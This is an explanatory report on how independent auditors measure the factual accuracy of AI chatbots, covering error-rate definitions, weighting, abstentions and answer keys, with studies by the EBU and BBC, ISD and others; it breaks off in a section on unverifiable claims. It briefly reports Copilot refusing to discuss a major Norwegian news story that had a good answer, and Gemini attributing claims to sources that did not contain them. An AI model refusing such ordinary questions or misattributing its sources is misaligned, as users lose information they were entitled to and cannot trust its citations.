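# Auditing the factual accuracy of AI chatbots across users and versions

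## What an outside audit of chatbot accuracy involves

An accuracy audit of an AI chatbot is a planned test of its answers by someone independent of the company that makes it. The auditor picks questions that people might ask, establishes the correct answers, puts the questions to the chatbot and counts the wrong replies. The result is usually an error rate, given as a percentage. Election groups, fact-checkers, consumer organizations and newsrooms have all published error rates, which differ widely even on the same subject.

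Studies of chatbots before the US midterm elections of November 2026 reported very different error rates. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) reported no verifiable factual error in 402 answers that its researchers collected in January and February from ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries. In June, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, reported that 12% of English answers to ordinary voter questions were outdated or inaccurate. McQue's NPR report *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) described a test of seven chatbots in which the error rate for October was 13.9%. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported that the company Forum AI found a factual error in nearly 36% of answers about elections.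 The studies used different chatbots, questions, dates and marking rules, so all four figures could be right.

### The system under test

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It has learned from an enormous body of writing which words tend to follow which. Given a question, it computes a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. It normally picks at random, weighted by these probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks something other than the most likely word. This randomness is the main reason the same question can get different answers when asked twice.

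Suppose a chatbot gives the right date for a deadline nine times in ten. An auditor who asks once will probably record a correct answer and miss the error, while one who asks five times has a 41% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.9⁵). De la Fuente and colleagues put each question to each model only once in a given language, so they told readers to treat the differences between models as only indicative.

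The public mostly uses language models through consumer apps, such as the ChatGPT website or phone app, which add other components to the model. The company gives the model instructions that it receives before the user's question. The app can usually search the web and give the model text from the pages it finds. Many apps also have a memory that carries over details from earlier conversations, and safeguards that block or redirect certain answers. Any of these can change what the user reads. For example, if a state moved its registration deadline after the model's training ended, the model may give the new date when the search finds a current page and the old date when it finds an outdated one.

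Programmers can also reach the same models through an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send questions and receive answers. Auditors can use it to send thousands of questions overnight, but it often lacks features of the consumer app, and its answers may differ from what the public sees. De la Fuente and colleagues used APIs for five of their six models, with web search switched on. Meta offered no comparable API, so the analysts typed every question into Meta AI by hand and reset the chatbot's memory after each one.

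A version is a particular combination of model, instructions, search and settings. A company may announce a new version under a new model name, or it may change the search or instructions without announcing it. Researchers at States United encountered an unannounced change halfway through their study. Around February 2, 2026, Google's AI search began answering election questions with a list of links instead of a written summary. Answers had averaged 224.5 words before the change, and many now had nine. The summaries returned on some later days, then disappeared again. This change matters when interpreting the study's zero errors, because a list of links contains no date to get wrong.

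### One question from start to finish

In a hypothetical audit of a single question, the auditor wants to know how often chatbots misinform people about voter registration deadlines in a fictional American state. Residents who register online or by mail must do so by October 19, 2026. After that, they can still register in person at the clerk's office through election day, November 3.

An auditor should first decide which people and questions the result is meant to describe, called the target population, and then word the questions to match. "What is the deadline for registering to vote?", with the name of the state, is clear and easy to mark, but a real person might type "can i still register" and mention neither the state nor the election. In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's study, current and former election officials advised on whether voters really ask the questions being tested.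 The invented auditor uses the clear wording and accepts that the result will describe people who phrase their questions that way.

The auditor next prepares an answer key, the verified facts used to mark the replies. For a registration deadline, the natural source is the state election office. States United explains that this office administers the deadline as well as publishing it, so a change appears there first. The auditor must also decide how much a correct answer has to contain. "October 19" is correct for online and mailed applications, but someone who reads it on October 25 will conclude that it is too late to register and stay home. The auditor therefore requires a full answer to give both that deadline and the later one. The auditor records this requirement, and the day the official page showed the dates, before reading any replies, because an auditor who reads them first can easily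 start accepting whatever most of them have in common.

The auditor then decides which chatbots to test, whether to use free or paid versions, whether to use the app or the API, where to test from, on which days, and how many times. The auditor settles on the free consumer apps of four companies and asks each app fifty times from inside the state during the first week of October, with a new account for every attempt. New accounts keep one test from influencing the next, but they lack the chat history a regular user would have, which makes the test somewhat less realistic. The British consumer organization Which? made a similar choice in September 2025 when it put 40 questions to six AI tools. According to Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?*, the testers used a clean browser each time and recorded video of every search.

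The auditor now has 200 replies to mark. Suppose 150 give both dates, 24 give October 19 but leave out registration in person, 10 give the deadline from the 2024 election, and 6 give some other wrong date. The last 10 are abstentions, in which the chatbot declines to answer or says that it does not know. At this stage the auditor decides how to define these groups and who sorts the replies into them (one person, several people working separately, or another language model). De la Fuente and colleagues used similar groups, including a separate one for replies like the 24, where the core answer is correct but a voter who followed it could still miss a deadline or lose a ballot.

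The auditor then publishes an error rate, which can be calculated from the 200 replies in several ways. The error rate is the share of answers marked wrong against the answer key, here 16 out of 200, or 8%. If the auditor also counts incomplete answers as wrong, it is 40 out of 200, or 20%. Leaving abstentions out of the total gives 16 out of 190, or about 8.4%. This choice makes a larger difference in real audits. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's 12% rises to 29% when incomplete answers are included, and its report gives both figures. Whichever rate the auditor chooses applies only to one wording of one question, asked from new accounts in one state, in four free apps, during one week, so the data would not support a headline such as "chatbots get 8% of election facts wrong."

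### Where the method comes from

Audits of this kind grew out of tests for racial discrimination. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) traces these tests to the 1970s, when economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development used them to detect discrimination in housing. In the best-known variant, researchers write two equivalent résumés, put a name such as Emily on one and Lakisha on the other, and send them to real employers. A single rejection doesn't show discrimination, because employers reject people for many reasons. But if researchers send many applications and assign the names at random, a gap in replies is hard to explain by anything except the name.

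Sandvig and colleagues proposed applying the method to internet platforms. Their opening example was SABRE, a reservation system that American Airlines built and then tuned to list the airline's own flights first. Regulators eventually forced American to disclose the sorting rules, but Sandvig and colleagues doubted that disclosure would do much for modern platforms, because what an algorithm does depends on its input data, and even experts who read the code disagree about its effects. (This is even more true of language models, whose behavior comes from billions of learned numbers.) They thought it better to study the outputs. Besides inspecting the code, they described four designs: surveying ordinary users about what they see, sending automated queries, creating fake users in software, and recruiting real people to run the tests. They thought the last was the most promising. Chatbot auditors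 now use versions of all four.

Researchers audited search engines before they audited chatbots. University at Buffalo's reading list *Algorithmic auditing* includes two studies from 2018 that audited Google Search for personalization and partisan bias, and by 2021 there was enough such work for a book-length review, *Auditing Algorithms* by Metaxa, Park and colleagues (2021). AI Democracy Projects' *Seeking Reliable Election Information* (2024) describes an early audit of chatbots, a workshop where more than 40 election officials and AI experts put 26 voter questions to five models and rated the replies. They judged more than half of the replies inaccurate, as PBS's *Chatbot info on U.S. elections is inaccurate, misleading* reported. Newer systems have long since replaced those five models, so the figure does not describe current chatbots.

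Auditors of chatbot accuracy must first know the correct answers, and much of the difficulty comes from this requirement. Résumé tests for discrimination did not have it, because they compared how two applicants were treated without judging who deserved the job. An audit of a platform also names a company, whereas the housing studies estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general. Sandvig and colleagues expected organized opposition to platform audits for this reason, and OpenAI and Anthropic did dispute parts of NPR's report.

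### Benchmarks, red-teaming and fact-checks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with stored answers that anyone, including a model's developer, can run on any model. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026), for instance, contains 22,000 pairs of questions and answers about British government services, generated from the government website gov.uk. Benchmarks are good for ranking models cheaply on identical material. But a benchmark alone does not show what a member of the public would have read in an app on a given day, and its stored answers go out of date when the rules change. The distinction between benchmarks and audits is not always clear in practice, because an auditor can use a benchmark's questions and some organizations call their audits benchmarks.

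In red-teaming, testers try to provoke the worst behavior a system is capable of. They may rephrase a request fifty times, and a single success counts as a finding. A high failure rate under such pressure is weak evidence about ordinary use, and vice versa. For each state, researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue wrote 15 ordinary questions and 5 leading ones based on false or disputed claims, and they kept the two sets separate. No model endorsed the misleading claims in more than 4% of cases, but the same models did noticeably worse on plain questions about how to vote. If the researchers had pooled the sets, the models' good results on conspiracy theories would have partly hidden their errors on deadlines. Which? mixed a few trap questions in with its ordinary ones, such as one about investing a £25,000 annual Isa allowance (a British tax-free savings limit that is really £20,000).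 ChatGPT and Copilot both missed the error. Such questions are fair because people do get these figures wrong, but the share of them in the test affects the overall score.

Fact-checking a single answer can show that a chatbot made a mistake, but finding out how often it makes them requires checking many more. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of the NPR story, reports that Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones. That one answer is enough to harm anyone who relied on it. In the same study, about a third of Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated.

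### Why outsiders do this, and what they stand to gain

Many people now rely on chatbots for facts. In a February 2026 survey, 49% of US adults said they use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, and 42% said they use them to search for information (Pew Research Center, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Only 8% said that October that they were asking chatbots for election information (Van Green, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, 2026).

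Without outside tests, the public would have mostly the companies' word for how accurate the answers are. When Which? showed its findings to OpenAI, a spokesperson replied that the newest default model was "the smartest and most accurate we've built", which may have been true but which readers couldn't check. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact argues in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* that AI companies should not be "marking their own homework", and has begun asking leading chatbots the same questions every day. It also cites the head of Microsoft AI, who told the BBC that there is now broad agreement on the need for independent auditors with access to the companies' systems. Access matters because the companies know things that outsiders have to guess, such as what people really ask and when a version changed. In principle, a company could therefore run a better audit than any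 outsider, but it also has a product to sell and can choose which results to release.

Auditors have their own interests. Some sell ratings or evaluation services, and alarming results help advertise them. Newsrooms that test chatbots are testing a competitor. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) describes publishers' fear that chatbots will answer readers' questions without sending them to the original story. Full Fact offers AI tools and training courses. Forum AI's chief executive, Campbell Brown, used to run news partnerships at Meta, whose chatbot was not among the four in Forum AI's study. She told The Star that she hoped to hold the model makers more accountable (*Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, 2026). A rival's findings can still be true, and Sandvig and colleagues point out that competitors' complaints led to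 the antitrust case over SABRE.

A conflict of interest of this kind is most harmful when readers cannot redo the marking themselves. Full Fact prints its questions and model answers in an appendix, and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue gives researchers its full dataset on request, so a company that thinks an answer was marked unfairly can identify the specific entry. Anthropic responded to the Forum AI study by asking for the underlying data.

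## What the error rate measures

A chatbot's chance of being wrong varies from question to question. It may nearly always name the capital of France correctly but often get a pension rule wrong, and it may do worse on the same question in one language than in another. An error rate averages these chances, so the auditor has to decide how much weight to give each one. To measure how often people receive wrong answers, the auditor should weight each chance by how often the question comes up.

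### A weighted average

For version *v* of a chatbot on date *t*, the error rate *R* is

$$R(v,t) = \sum_{g}\sum_{q} w_{g,q}\; p_{g,q}(v,t)$$

The letter *g* stands for a group of users, such as people who write in Spanish, and *q* for a question. The weight $w_{g,q}$ is the share of the target population's questions in which group *g* asks question *q*, and the weights add up to 1. The term $p_{g,q}(v,t)$ is the probability that version *v*, on date *t*, gives group *g* a wrong answer to question *q*. The two Σ signs mean that one multiplies the weight by the probability for every group and question, then adds up the results. The date is separate from the version because facts change too. A chatbot that names the pope from memory can become wrong when a new pope is elected, even if nobody has altered the chatbot.

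Outside auditors lack the company's records of what people ask, so they estimate *R* from a sample. If they could draw questions at random from real use, common questions would turn up more often, and a simple percentage would already reflect how often people ask each one. Most auditors write or select their own questions, so a simple percentage gives a question that one person in a million asks the same weight as one that everybody asks.

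Suppose a chatbot has users in three languages. English speakers ask 70% of the questions and get wrong answers 8% of the time, Spanish speakers ask 20% and get wrong answers 12% of the time, and Vietnamese speakers ask 10% and get wrong answers 21% of the time. The error rate is 0.70 × 8 + 0.20 × 12 + 0.10 × 21, or 10.1%. An auditor who tests the three languages equally and takes the plain average gets 13.7%, which would be the error rate only if each language accounted for a third of the questions. Testing the languages equally is still sensible, because it yields enough Vietnamese answers to measure that group properly, but the auditor should then weight each language's error rate by its share of the questions.

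Now suppose the app becomes more popular among Spanish and Vietnamese speakers, and the shares become 50%, 30% and 20%. The overall error rate rises to 11.8%, although the chatbot hasn't changed. If the company then releases a better version, with error rates of 7%, 11% and 20%, the overall rate falls to 10.8%. That is still higher than the original 10.1%, even though every group gets more accurate answers than at the start. Holding the weights fixed therefore shows whether the chatbot has improved, while updating them shows how often people are now getting wrong answers.

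### The EBU and BBC study

The probability *p* depends on what the auditor calls wrong, and *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) shows how much. The BBC led this study with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Between May 24 and June 10, 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions in 14 languages to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists marked just over 3,000 answers, but the main figures describe only the 2,709 answers to 30 questions that all the broadcasters used.

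The organizers started from a long list of questions that audiences had typed into search engines. They kept the 30 for which the most broadcasters had published material a chatbot could use, ranging from "Who is the Pope?" to "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" They didn't select for difficulty or try to trick the chatbots. Coordinating 22 organizations took time, so they had to settle the list well in advance and it included fewer fast-moving stories. Chatbots do badly on those, so the list was probably somewhat easier than a normal week's news.

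The test also differed from ordinary use in two ways. Each question began with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible", which few people would type, and broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their websites lifted the blocks for the test. These choices made sense for organizations that wanted to know what chatbots do with their journalism.

The 271 journalists rated each answer without knowing which chatbot had written it. They rated its accuracy, with a separate question about direct quotes, and its sourcing, separation of opinion from fact, context, and editorialization. Editorialization means adding a slant that the cited source lacks. For each criterion, they could choose no issues, some issues, significant issues or don't know. On accuracy, "some issues" meant minor mistakes that would not materially mislead the reader, and "significant issues" meant mistakes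 that could. The journalists judged each answer by the facts on the day the chatbot gave it, and project teams then checked the "significant issues" ratings for evidence.

The study found that 81% of the 2,709 answers had an issue of any kind, minor or significant, 45% had at least one significant issue, and 20% had a significant issue with accuracy, including quotation. The appendix gives enough detail to calculate accuracy rates without the question about quotes. On that measure, 464 answers (17%) had a significant factual inaccuracy, and 48% had a minor or significant one.

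The EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), stated in its headline that chatbots misrepresent the news 45% of the time. That wording is too strong, because an answer could count toward the 45% just for having no link to a source. Either the 17% or the 20% is a better measure of how often the chatbots got the news materially wrong.

All of these figures also depend on weights that the organizers never chose deliberately. Each chatbot supplied about a quarter of the answers, and their rates of significant issues were 76% for Gemini, 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. But people do not use the four equally, and ChatGPT was the most used tool in a survey of British adults by Which? in September 2025. If ChatGPT had 70% of use and the others 10% each, the overall rate would fall from 45% to about 40%. Each broadcaster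 also counted about equally, so Georgia's GPB influenced the total about as much as Germany's ARD, which serves a far larger country.

The choice of question mattered even more. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries will host the 2026 World Cup had a significant issue, compared with 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war. The average was about 15% for the six questions with the fewest problems and about 44% for the six with the most.

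### What to count as an error

The error rate depends on whether auditors mark whole answers or single claims. In late May 2025, after Leo XIV had succeeded Pope Francis, the Dutch broadcaster NOS asked Copilot who the pope was. Copilot replied that the current pope was Francis, born Jorge Mario Bergoglio, and that he had died on April 21, 2025. Two of these three claims are true, so the error rate by claim is 33%, but the answer to the question is wrong. ChatGPT made the same mistake in Swedish and added that Francis was elected in 2013 and was the first Latin American and the first Jesuit pope. Those extra facts would lower its error rate by claim without making its answer to the question any more correct.

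Marking whole answers has the opposite problem, because it penalizes length. If each claim independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, an answer with five claims has a 10% chance of containing an error and an answer with twenty has a 33% chance. A chatbot could therefore improve its score by writing less. For a question with one definite answer, it seems best to mark whether the reader got that answer and to count errors in the surrounding text separately.

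Severity is harder to mark consistently because it depends on what the reader wants the answer for. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) gives an example in which Perplexity said Vladimir Putin had been president for 25 years. A journalist at the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT called this "fundamentally wrong", because Putin was prime minister for four of those years. The answer is false, but it would hardly mislead a reader who wanted to know roughly how long Putin has been in power, while a student could lose marks for repeating it. Perplexity also said that Czech law bans surrogacy, when the law neither permits nor forbids it. A couple planning a surrogacy might give up their plans if they believed this.

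An auditor can reduce the guesswork by defining the harm in advance. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) presents the study behind NPR's 13.9% and also reports that 5.9% of the answers could have made a voter miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. This criterion is stricter than the EBU's test of whether an answer could materially mislead, because some misleading answers, such as naming the wrong pope, would rarely harm anyone.

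An answer can also mislead by leaving something out. When the Belgian broadcaster VRT asked whether climate change was getting better, ChatGPT replied that of 219 extreme weather events analyzed in 2024, climate change had intensified 25. A reader would conclude that it played a part in about one disaster in nine. According to the source, researchers had recorded 219 disasters but had enough information to study only 29 of them in detail, and climate change had intensified 25 of those 29, or 86%. The word "analyzed" is false, but changing it to "recorded" would make the sentence true and just as misleading, and an auditor who checks each statement against the facts would pass it. The EBU study could catch such cases because it rated context separately, and it found significant context problems in 14% of answers.

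Bad sourcing needs its own figure, separate from factual errors. If a chatbot correctly replies that Türkiye is not in the EU but gives no link, the EBU study still counts the answer as having a significant issue because it lacks a direct source. This rule had a large effect on Gemini, which gave no direct source in 42% of its answers. In 54%, it made claims about its sources that were wrong or unverifiable, such as "according to Radio France" with a link to another publisher or no link. No other chatbot made such claims in more than 4% of its answers. The EBU suggests that the instruction to use a particular broadcaster's material may have prompted this behavior, in which case part of Gemini's 76% came from how the testers worded their questions.

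The ranking is very different when sourcing problems are excluded. Gemini had the fewest significant factual inaccuracies of the four chatbots, at 14%, and ChatGPT had the most, at 20%. Sourcing matters to broadcasters, because false attributions damage their reputation, and to readers, who need links to check what they are told. But an error rate that counts missing links along with false statements will mislead most people about how often the chatbot is wrong.

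An abstention can be a failure or a correct answer. Copilot refused to discuss the Frosta case, in which a doctor was accused of abusing patients and which was one of Norway's biggest news stories in the past year or more. A good answer existed, so the refusal would have served users poorly. On another question, a BBC journalist complained that Gemini tried to give an explanation when the accurate reply was "we don't know", so an abstention would have been correct. Auditors can account for both cases by marking in the answer key, in advance, the questions that nobody can yet answer.

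For the remaining questions the auditor must choose how to count abstentions, and the choice can reverse a comparison. In the voting study, Gardner reports, 32% of Spanish answers were a refusal, an error message or no answer, against 14% for the same questions in English. Suppose that 10% of the real answers were wrong in each language. The error rates then depend on the rule:

| Treatment of abstentions | English | Spanish |
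|---|---|---|
| Left out of the total | 10% | 10% |
| Kept in the total, counted as right | 8.6% | 6.8% |
| Kept in the total, counted as wrong | 22.6% | 38.8% |

Spanish speakers appear to be served equally well, slightly better or much worse, depending on how abstentions are counted. Counting abstentions as right rewards a chatbot for refusing every question, while counting them as wrong rewards guessing. OpenAI researchers cited by the EBU find that the usual ways of training and testing language models also reward guessing. Publishing the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately avoids the problem and lets readers combine them as they like.

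The EBU study left out refusals, but this hardly mattered because the chatbots refused only 17 of 3,113 questions. It would have mattered more a year earlier. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found that chatbots' non-response rate in its tests fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero in August 2025.

### Did the chatbots improve between the two BBC rounds?

The BBC had run a similar test alone in December 2024. Press Gazette reported that the BBC asked the chatbots 100 news questions and told them to use BBC sources where possible. The EBU report compares the 362 answers from that round with the BBC's 237 answers from the 2025 round. The share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with a significant accuracy issue fell from 31% to 25%.

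If the answers were independent, chance alone could produce a gap of seven or eight points between samples of this size. The 14-point fall is therefore probably not due to chance alone, but the six-point fall in accuracy may be. The actual margins are wider because several chatbots often fail on the same question.

Even a difference too large to be due to chance would not necessarily mean that the chatbots improved, because the BBC also changed the questions and the chatbot versions between rounds. The second set of questions covered fewer rapidly developing stories, which probably made it easier. The BBC also switched from the Enterprise version of ChatGPT and the Pro versions of Copilot and Perplexity to free versions of all three, which if anything should have made the results worse. These changes may partly cancel out, but nobody can tell by how much.

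Accuracy improved for Gemini and Copilot but not for ChatGPT or Perplexity. The share of Gemini's answers with significant accuracy issues fell from 46% to 25%. ChatGPT's default model was listed as GPT-4o in both rounds. Gemini's sourcing remained about as poor as before, with significant issues in 47% of answers, while Copilot's rate of significant sourcing issues fell from 27% to 10%. Overall, problems with context fell from 22% to 13%, and problems separating opinion from fact fell from 12% to 3%, so much of the overall gain came from reducing faults other than false statements.

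All of this describes chatbots that companies have since replaced. OpenAI had moved free users of ChatGPT to GPT-5 by October 16, 2025, a few days before the study came out. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) was still citing the 45% figure in July 2026.

### Published rates side by side

Two figures from September 2026, on money and shopping, are higher than those for news, but the money figure counts omissions as well as false statements. *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) describes a test by Saturn, a British company that sells AI to financial advice firms. Saturn asked 17 current models 121 questions five times each and failed 57% of the answers. An answer passed only if it contained every figure, rule, warning and deadline that Saturn required. More than half of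 the failures were omissions. Invented rules and outdated guidance together made up 8.4% of failures, or about 5% of all answers. The 57% also weights every model equally. Free models failed 63% of the time and paid ones 49%, so if nine in ten people used free models, the figure would be about 62%.

Cawley (2026), in *Study*, reported that chatbots were wrong 86% of the time in a shopping test by Product.ai, which put 220 questions to the free and paid versions of four chatbots. But the 86% counts "factual conflicts", which include product specifications on which the chatbots disagreed. Since a disagreement involves more than one answer, the figure is probably the share of questions with at least one conflict, although the article describes it as a share of responses. The share of questions with a conflict grows with the number of chatbots tested. If each of eight versions had a 20% chance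 of giving a wrong price, independently of the others, at least one would be wrong on 83% of questions.

Other published numbers are not average error rates. The scores that Which? gave six AI tools, from 55 to 71 out of 100, combine accuracy with relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility, so ChatGPT's 64 does not mean that 36% of its answers were wrong. Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, reported that chatbots got basic information wrong at rates as high as 48% in a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides. The 48% is the worst result, not the typical one. The "nearly a third" of voting answers in Nix (2026), in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*, includes incomplete answers as well as outdated ones.

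The table gives the unit, threshold and denominator behind the main figures. A ranking by percentage, with voting first and shopping last, would mostly reflect how strictly each group marked answers.

| Subject and source | Rate | Unit | What counted | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, EBU | 45% | Whole answer | Any significant issue, including missing sources | 2,709 answers to 30 questions, without refusals |
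| News, EBU | 20% | Whole answer | Significant inaccuracy or misquotation | The same 2,709 answers |
| Voting, Gardner | 13.9% | Whole answer | A stated fact outdated or inaccurate | October sample of answers about how to vote |
| Finance, Randall | 57% | Whole answer | Any required item wrong or missing | 121 questions, five runs each, 17 models |
| Shopping, Cawley | 86% | Probably the question | Any factual conflict, including disagreement between chatbots | Probably the 220 questions |

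## When a fact is settled enough to serve as the answer key

The state election office can supply the correct answer to a question about a voter registration deadline. But people also ask chatbots about matters where the facts are still changing, the sources conflict or nobody knows the answer, and the auditor has to decide which of these belong in the answer key. A few bad entries in the key can make an accurate chatbot look more than twice as error-prone as it is.

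### Conditions for a usable entry

Each question in the answer key should have one correct answer that holds for a stated date and place. The answer should come from a source that has authority over the fact and is independent of the chatbot being tested.

Many questions that look precise have more than one correct answer. In 2024, OpenAI researchers built SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions with stored answers (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). They did not allow questions such as where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would be right. The question had to ask for the city or the company. Some ambiguous questions still got through, such as one that asked for the distance between two cities without specifying driving or flying.

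Wei and colleagues dealt with change over time by using only facts that stay the same. An auditor of public chatbots can't do that, because people ask about current prices, deadlines and officeholders. The auditor therefore needs to date each entry and check it again at the time of the test. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examined the questions in five older sets whose answers can change, and found that between 24% and 64% of the stored answers were out of date by July 2025. One set still gave China as the most populous country, although India has overtaken it. Depending on the set, 17% to 24% of GPT-4o-mini's replies to the time-sensitive questions were up to date but would have counted as wrong. Jiang and colleagues looked up the current answers with an automated search that made some mistakes, so the true percentages are probably somewhat lower.

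Location matters when rules differ within a country. In the United Kingdom, most working-age adults in England pay for prescriptions, while prescriptions are free in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. An auditor testing the question "Do I have to pay for a prescription?" can name the nation, which makes the answer easy to mark. If the question leaves it out, as many people would, the key should require an answer that explains the difference. If the key included only the English rule, the auditor would pass an answer that misleads a reader in Cardiff.

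A source has authority over a fact if it decides the fact or holds the original record. Wei and colleagues found that history.com and Wikipedia give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the US Naval Reserve. Counting the other websites that give each date would not settle the matter, because websites copy from one another. The Navy's record would probably settle it, and an auditor who can't obtain that record should drop the question.

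Independence means that the chatbot's mistakes cannot get into the answer key. If the auditor asks ChatGPT to draft the correct answers and then tests ChatGPT, any error it makes both times counts as correct. A less obvious problem arises when the auditor and the chatbot rely on the same web page. If the page is out of date, both will be wrong in the same way, and the audit will record the chatbot's answer as correct.

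### Truth, verification and agreement with a source

A claim is true if things are as it describes them. It is verified if someone has found good evidence for it, and it agrees with a source if the source contains it. In late May 2025, the claim that Francis was pope was false, even though it agreed with thousands of older articles. A claim about what a village shop charged for bread in 1911 may be true even if no evidence survives.

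Auditors check an answer against a source to judge whether it is true, so their judgment is only as reliable as the source. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the common shortcut of checking only whether the page cited in an AI-written report supports the claim. The cited page may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked, so a claim can pass this test and still conflict with the rest of the research.

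### What each kind of source can settle

An official record is usually the best source for facts that an office decides or registers, such as a tax rate, a court judgment or a certified election result. It is less reliable when the office has something to defend. If a government says how many civilians its army has killed, the statement is good evidence of what the government claims, but the auditor needs other evidence for the number. Official pages can also be out of date, and an office has no authority outside its territory.

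News reports can settle recent public events, such as who resigned or what a minister said in a speech. Early reports of a disaster are less reliable. Suppose an earthquake strikes in the morning. By noon the interior ministry has confirmed 40 deaths, by evening a news agency has counted 65 from hospital reports, and a month later the official toll is 212. If a chatbot said at noon that the ministry had confirmed 40 deaths, the auditor should mark it correct despite the later figure. If it said instead that the earthquake had killed 40 people, it was probably wrong even at noon, though nobody could have proved it then. The auditor can leave the toll out of the key until it is stable or ask how many deaths the ministry had confirmed by a stated hour. An auditor who takes all the questions from one broadcaster's reports, such as the BBC's, also adopts its choice of subjects.

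A fact-checker's verdict settles one claim, as worded, on the evidence available that day. These verdicts are useful to auditors because fact-checkers have already collected the evidence and focus on claims that are circulating. But auditors can make mistakes if they apply a verdict to a slightly different claim. Suppose a politician says that crime has doubled, and a fact-checker rates this "misleading" because burglaries doubled but total crime did not. A chatbot that says burglaries doubled is correct, but a grader who sees only the verdict may mark it wrong. The answer key should therefore include the underlying figures as well as the verdict. Auditors should also record when the fact-check was published, since a chatbot that searches the web may find it and change its answer.

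Expert consensus is most useful for scientific and causal questions. Decades of research have settled that smoking causes lung cancer, which nobody could look up in a register. Economists often dispute whether a particular minimum wage increase reduced employment, because they cannot observe the same city at the same time without the increase. The answer key can safely include the size of the increase, the date it took effect and what a named study found. If the auditor includes the causal question itself, the correct answer is that economists disagree, and a plain yes or no is wrong.

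An answer key that relies on one expert working alone, rather than on a consensus, could contain many mistakes. Huang and colleagues asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in long AI-written reports about their own fields. Among the claims, they hid some whose status they already knew, mostly sentences into which they had inserted an error. Working alone, the specialists judged only 60.8% of these correctly. They then reviewed the evidence each time an AI checker disagreed with the recorded verdict, and after four rounds their accuracy was 90.9%. The claims were unusually hard, though, and some of the gain may have come from spending more time on the material.

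### CitizenQuery-UK

An answer key based on official records can still differ from them. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* presents CitizenQuery-UK, a dataset about government services. The researchers copied the text of 2,781 pages from gov.uk and had a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, write 22,066 questions and answers from it. The model also gave each question an imaginary asker, with an age group, income, level of education and home nation. The researchers modeled the wording on real posts from online forums, mainly Reddit, to make it more natural.

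Three people reviewed the same sample of 100 pairs twice, and the researchers adjusted the model's instructions partly in response to feedback. For scoring, they assumed that every stored answer perfectly represents the relevant text on gov.uk, but a sample of 100 is too small to establish this. Even if the reviewers had found no mistakes, the usual statistical margin would allow for up to 3% of all entries, or about 660, to be wrong.

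The researchers then tested 11 models. A language model acting as judge split each reply into separate claims and checked them against the stored answer. The score, from 0 to 1, combines the share of the reply's claims that the stored answer supports with how fully the reply covers the stored facts. A true claim that the stored answer leaves out lowers the score, so a score of 0.80 does not mean that 20% of the claims were false.

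When the models received the questions without sample answers, average scores ranged from 0.75 for Kimi K2 to 0.87 for Claude 4.5 Haiku. (The four ChatGPT models received only 500 questions, while the others received 7,355.) Every model's median was higher than its average. ChatGPT o3, for instance, had a median of 0.96 and an average of 0.81, because most of its replies matched the stored answers closely and a minority matched them badly. The Open Data Institute, the British organization that led the study, concludes that such inconsistency undermines trust. But the answer key may have caused some of the low scores, since a correct reply to an ambiguous question can differ greatly from the stored answer.

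Other scores look too high. Claude's replies contained on average about 17 more claims than the stored answers, which were about 500 characters long. Suppose a stored answer contains ten facts and Claude's reply makes 27 claims. For the reply to score 0.87, the ten facts would have to support at least 77% of its claims, or about 21. Either many of the claims overlapped or the model judge accepted claims that were not in the stored answer.

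Generating the questions from gov.uk also limits what the test can measure. Every question came from a page that was supposed to answer it, whereas real people also ask things that no page covers. The models declined to answer at most 1.4% of the questions, and the Open Data Institute argues that AI should be readier to say "I don't know". That may be good advice, but the test can't show whether the models would do so when no answer exists. The number of questions on each topic also follows the number of gov.uk pages about it, which may differ greatly from how often people ask about it.

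The imaginary users come from all four UK nations, but the researchers treat gov.uk as the only authority. The governments in Edinburgh, Cardiff and Belfast are largely responsible for health and education in their own nations, so a model could lose points for giving a Scottish user the correct Scottish rule if the stored answer was the English one.

### False and unverifiable claims

Sometimes the auditor finds no evidence for or against a claim. *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) measured how common this is when a model writes at length. GPT-5-mini wrote about a million encyclopedia articles from memory, starting with the American engineer Vannevar Bush and following links from article to article, up to six links away. The subjects became steadily more obscure, and Wikipedia covered only about half of those six links away.

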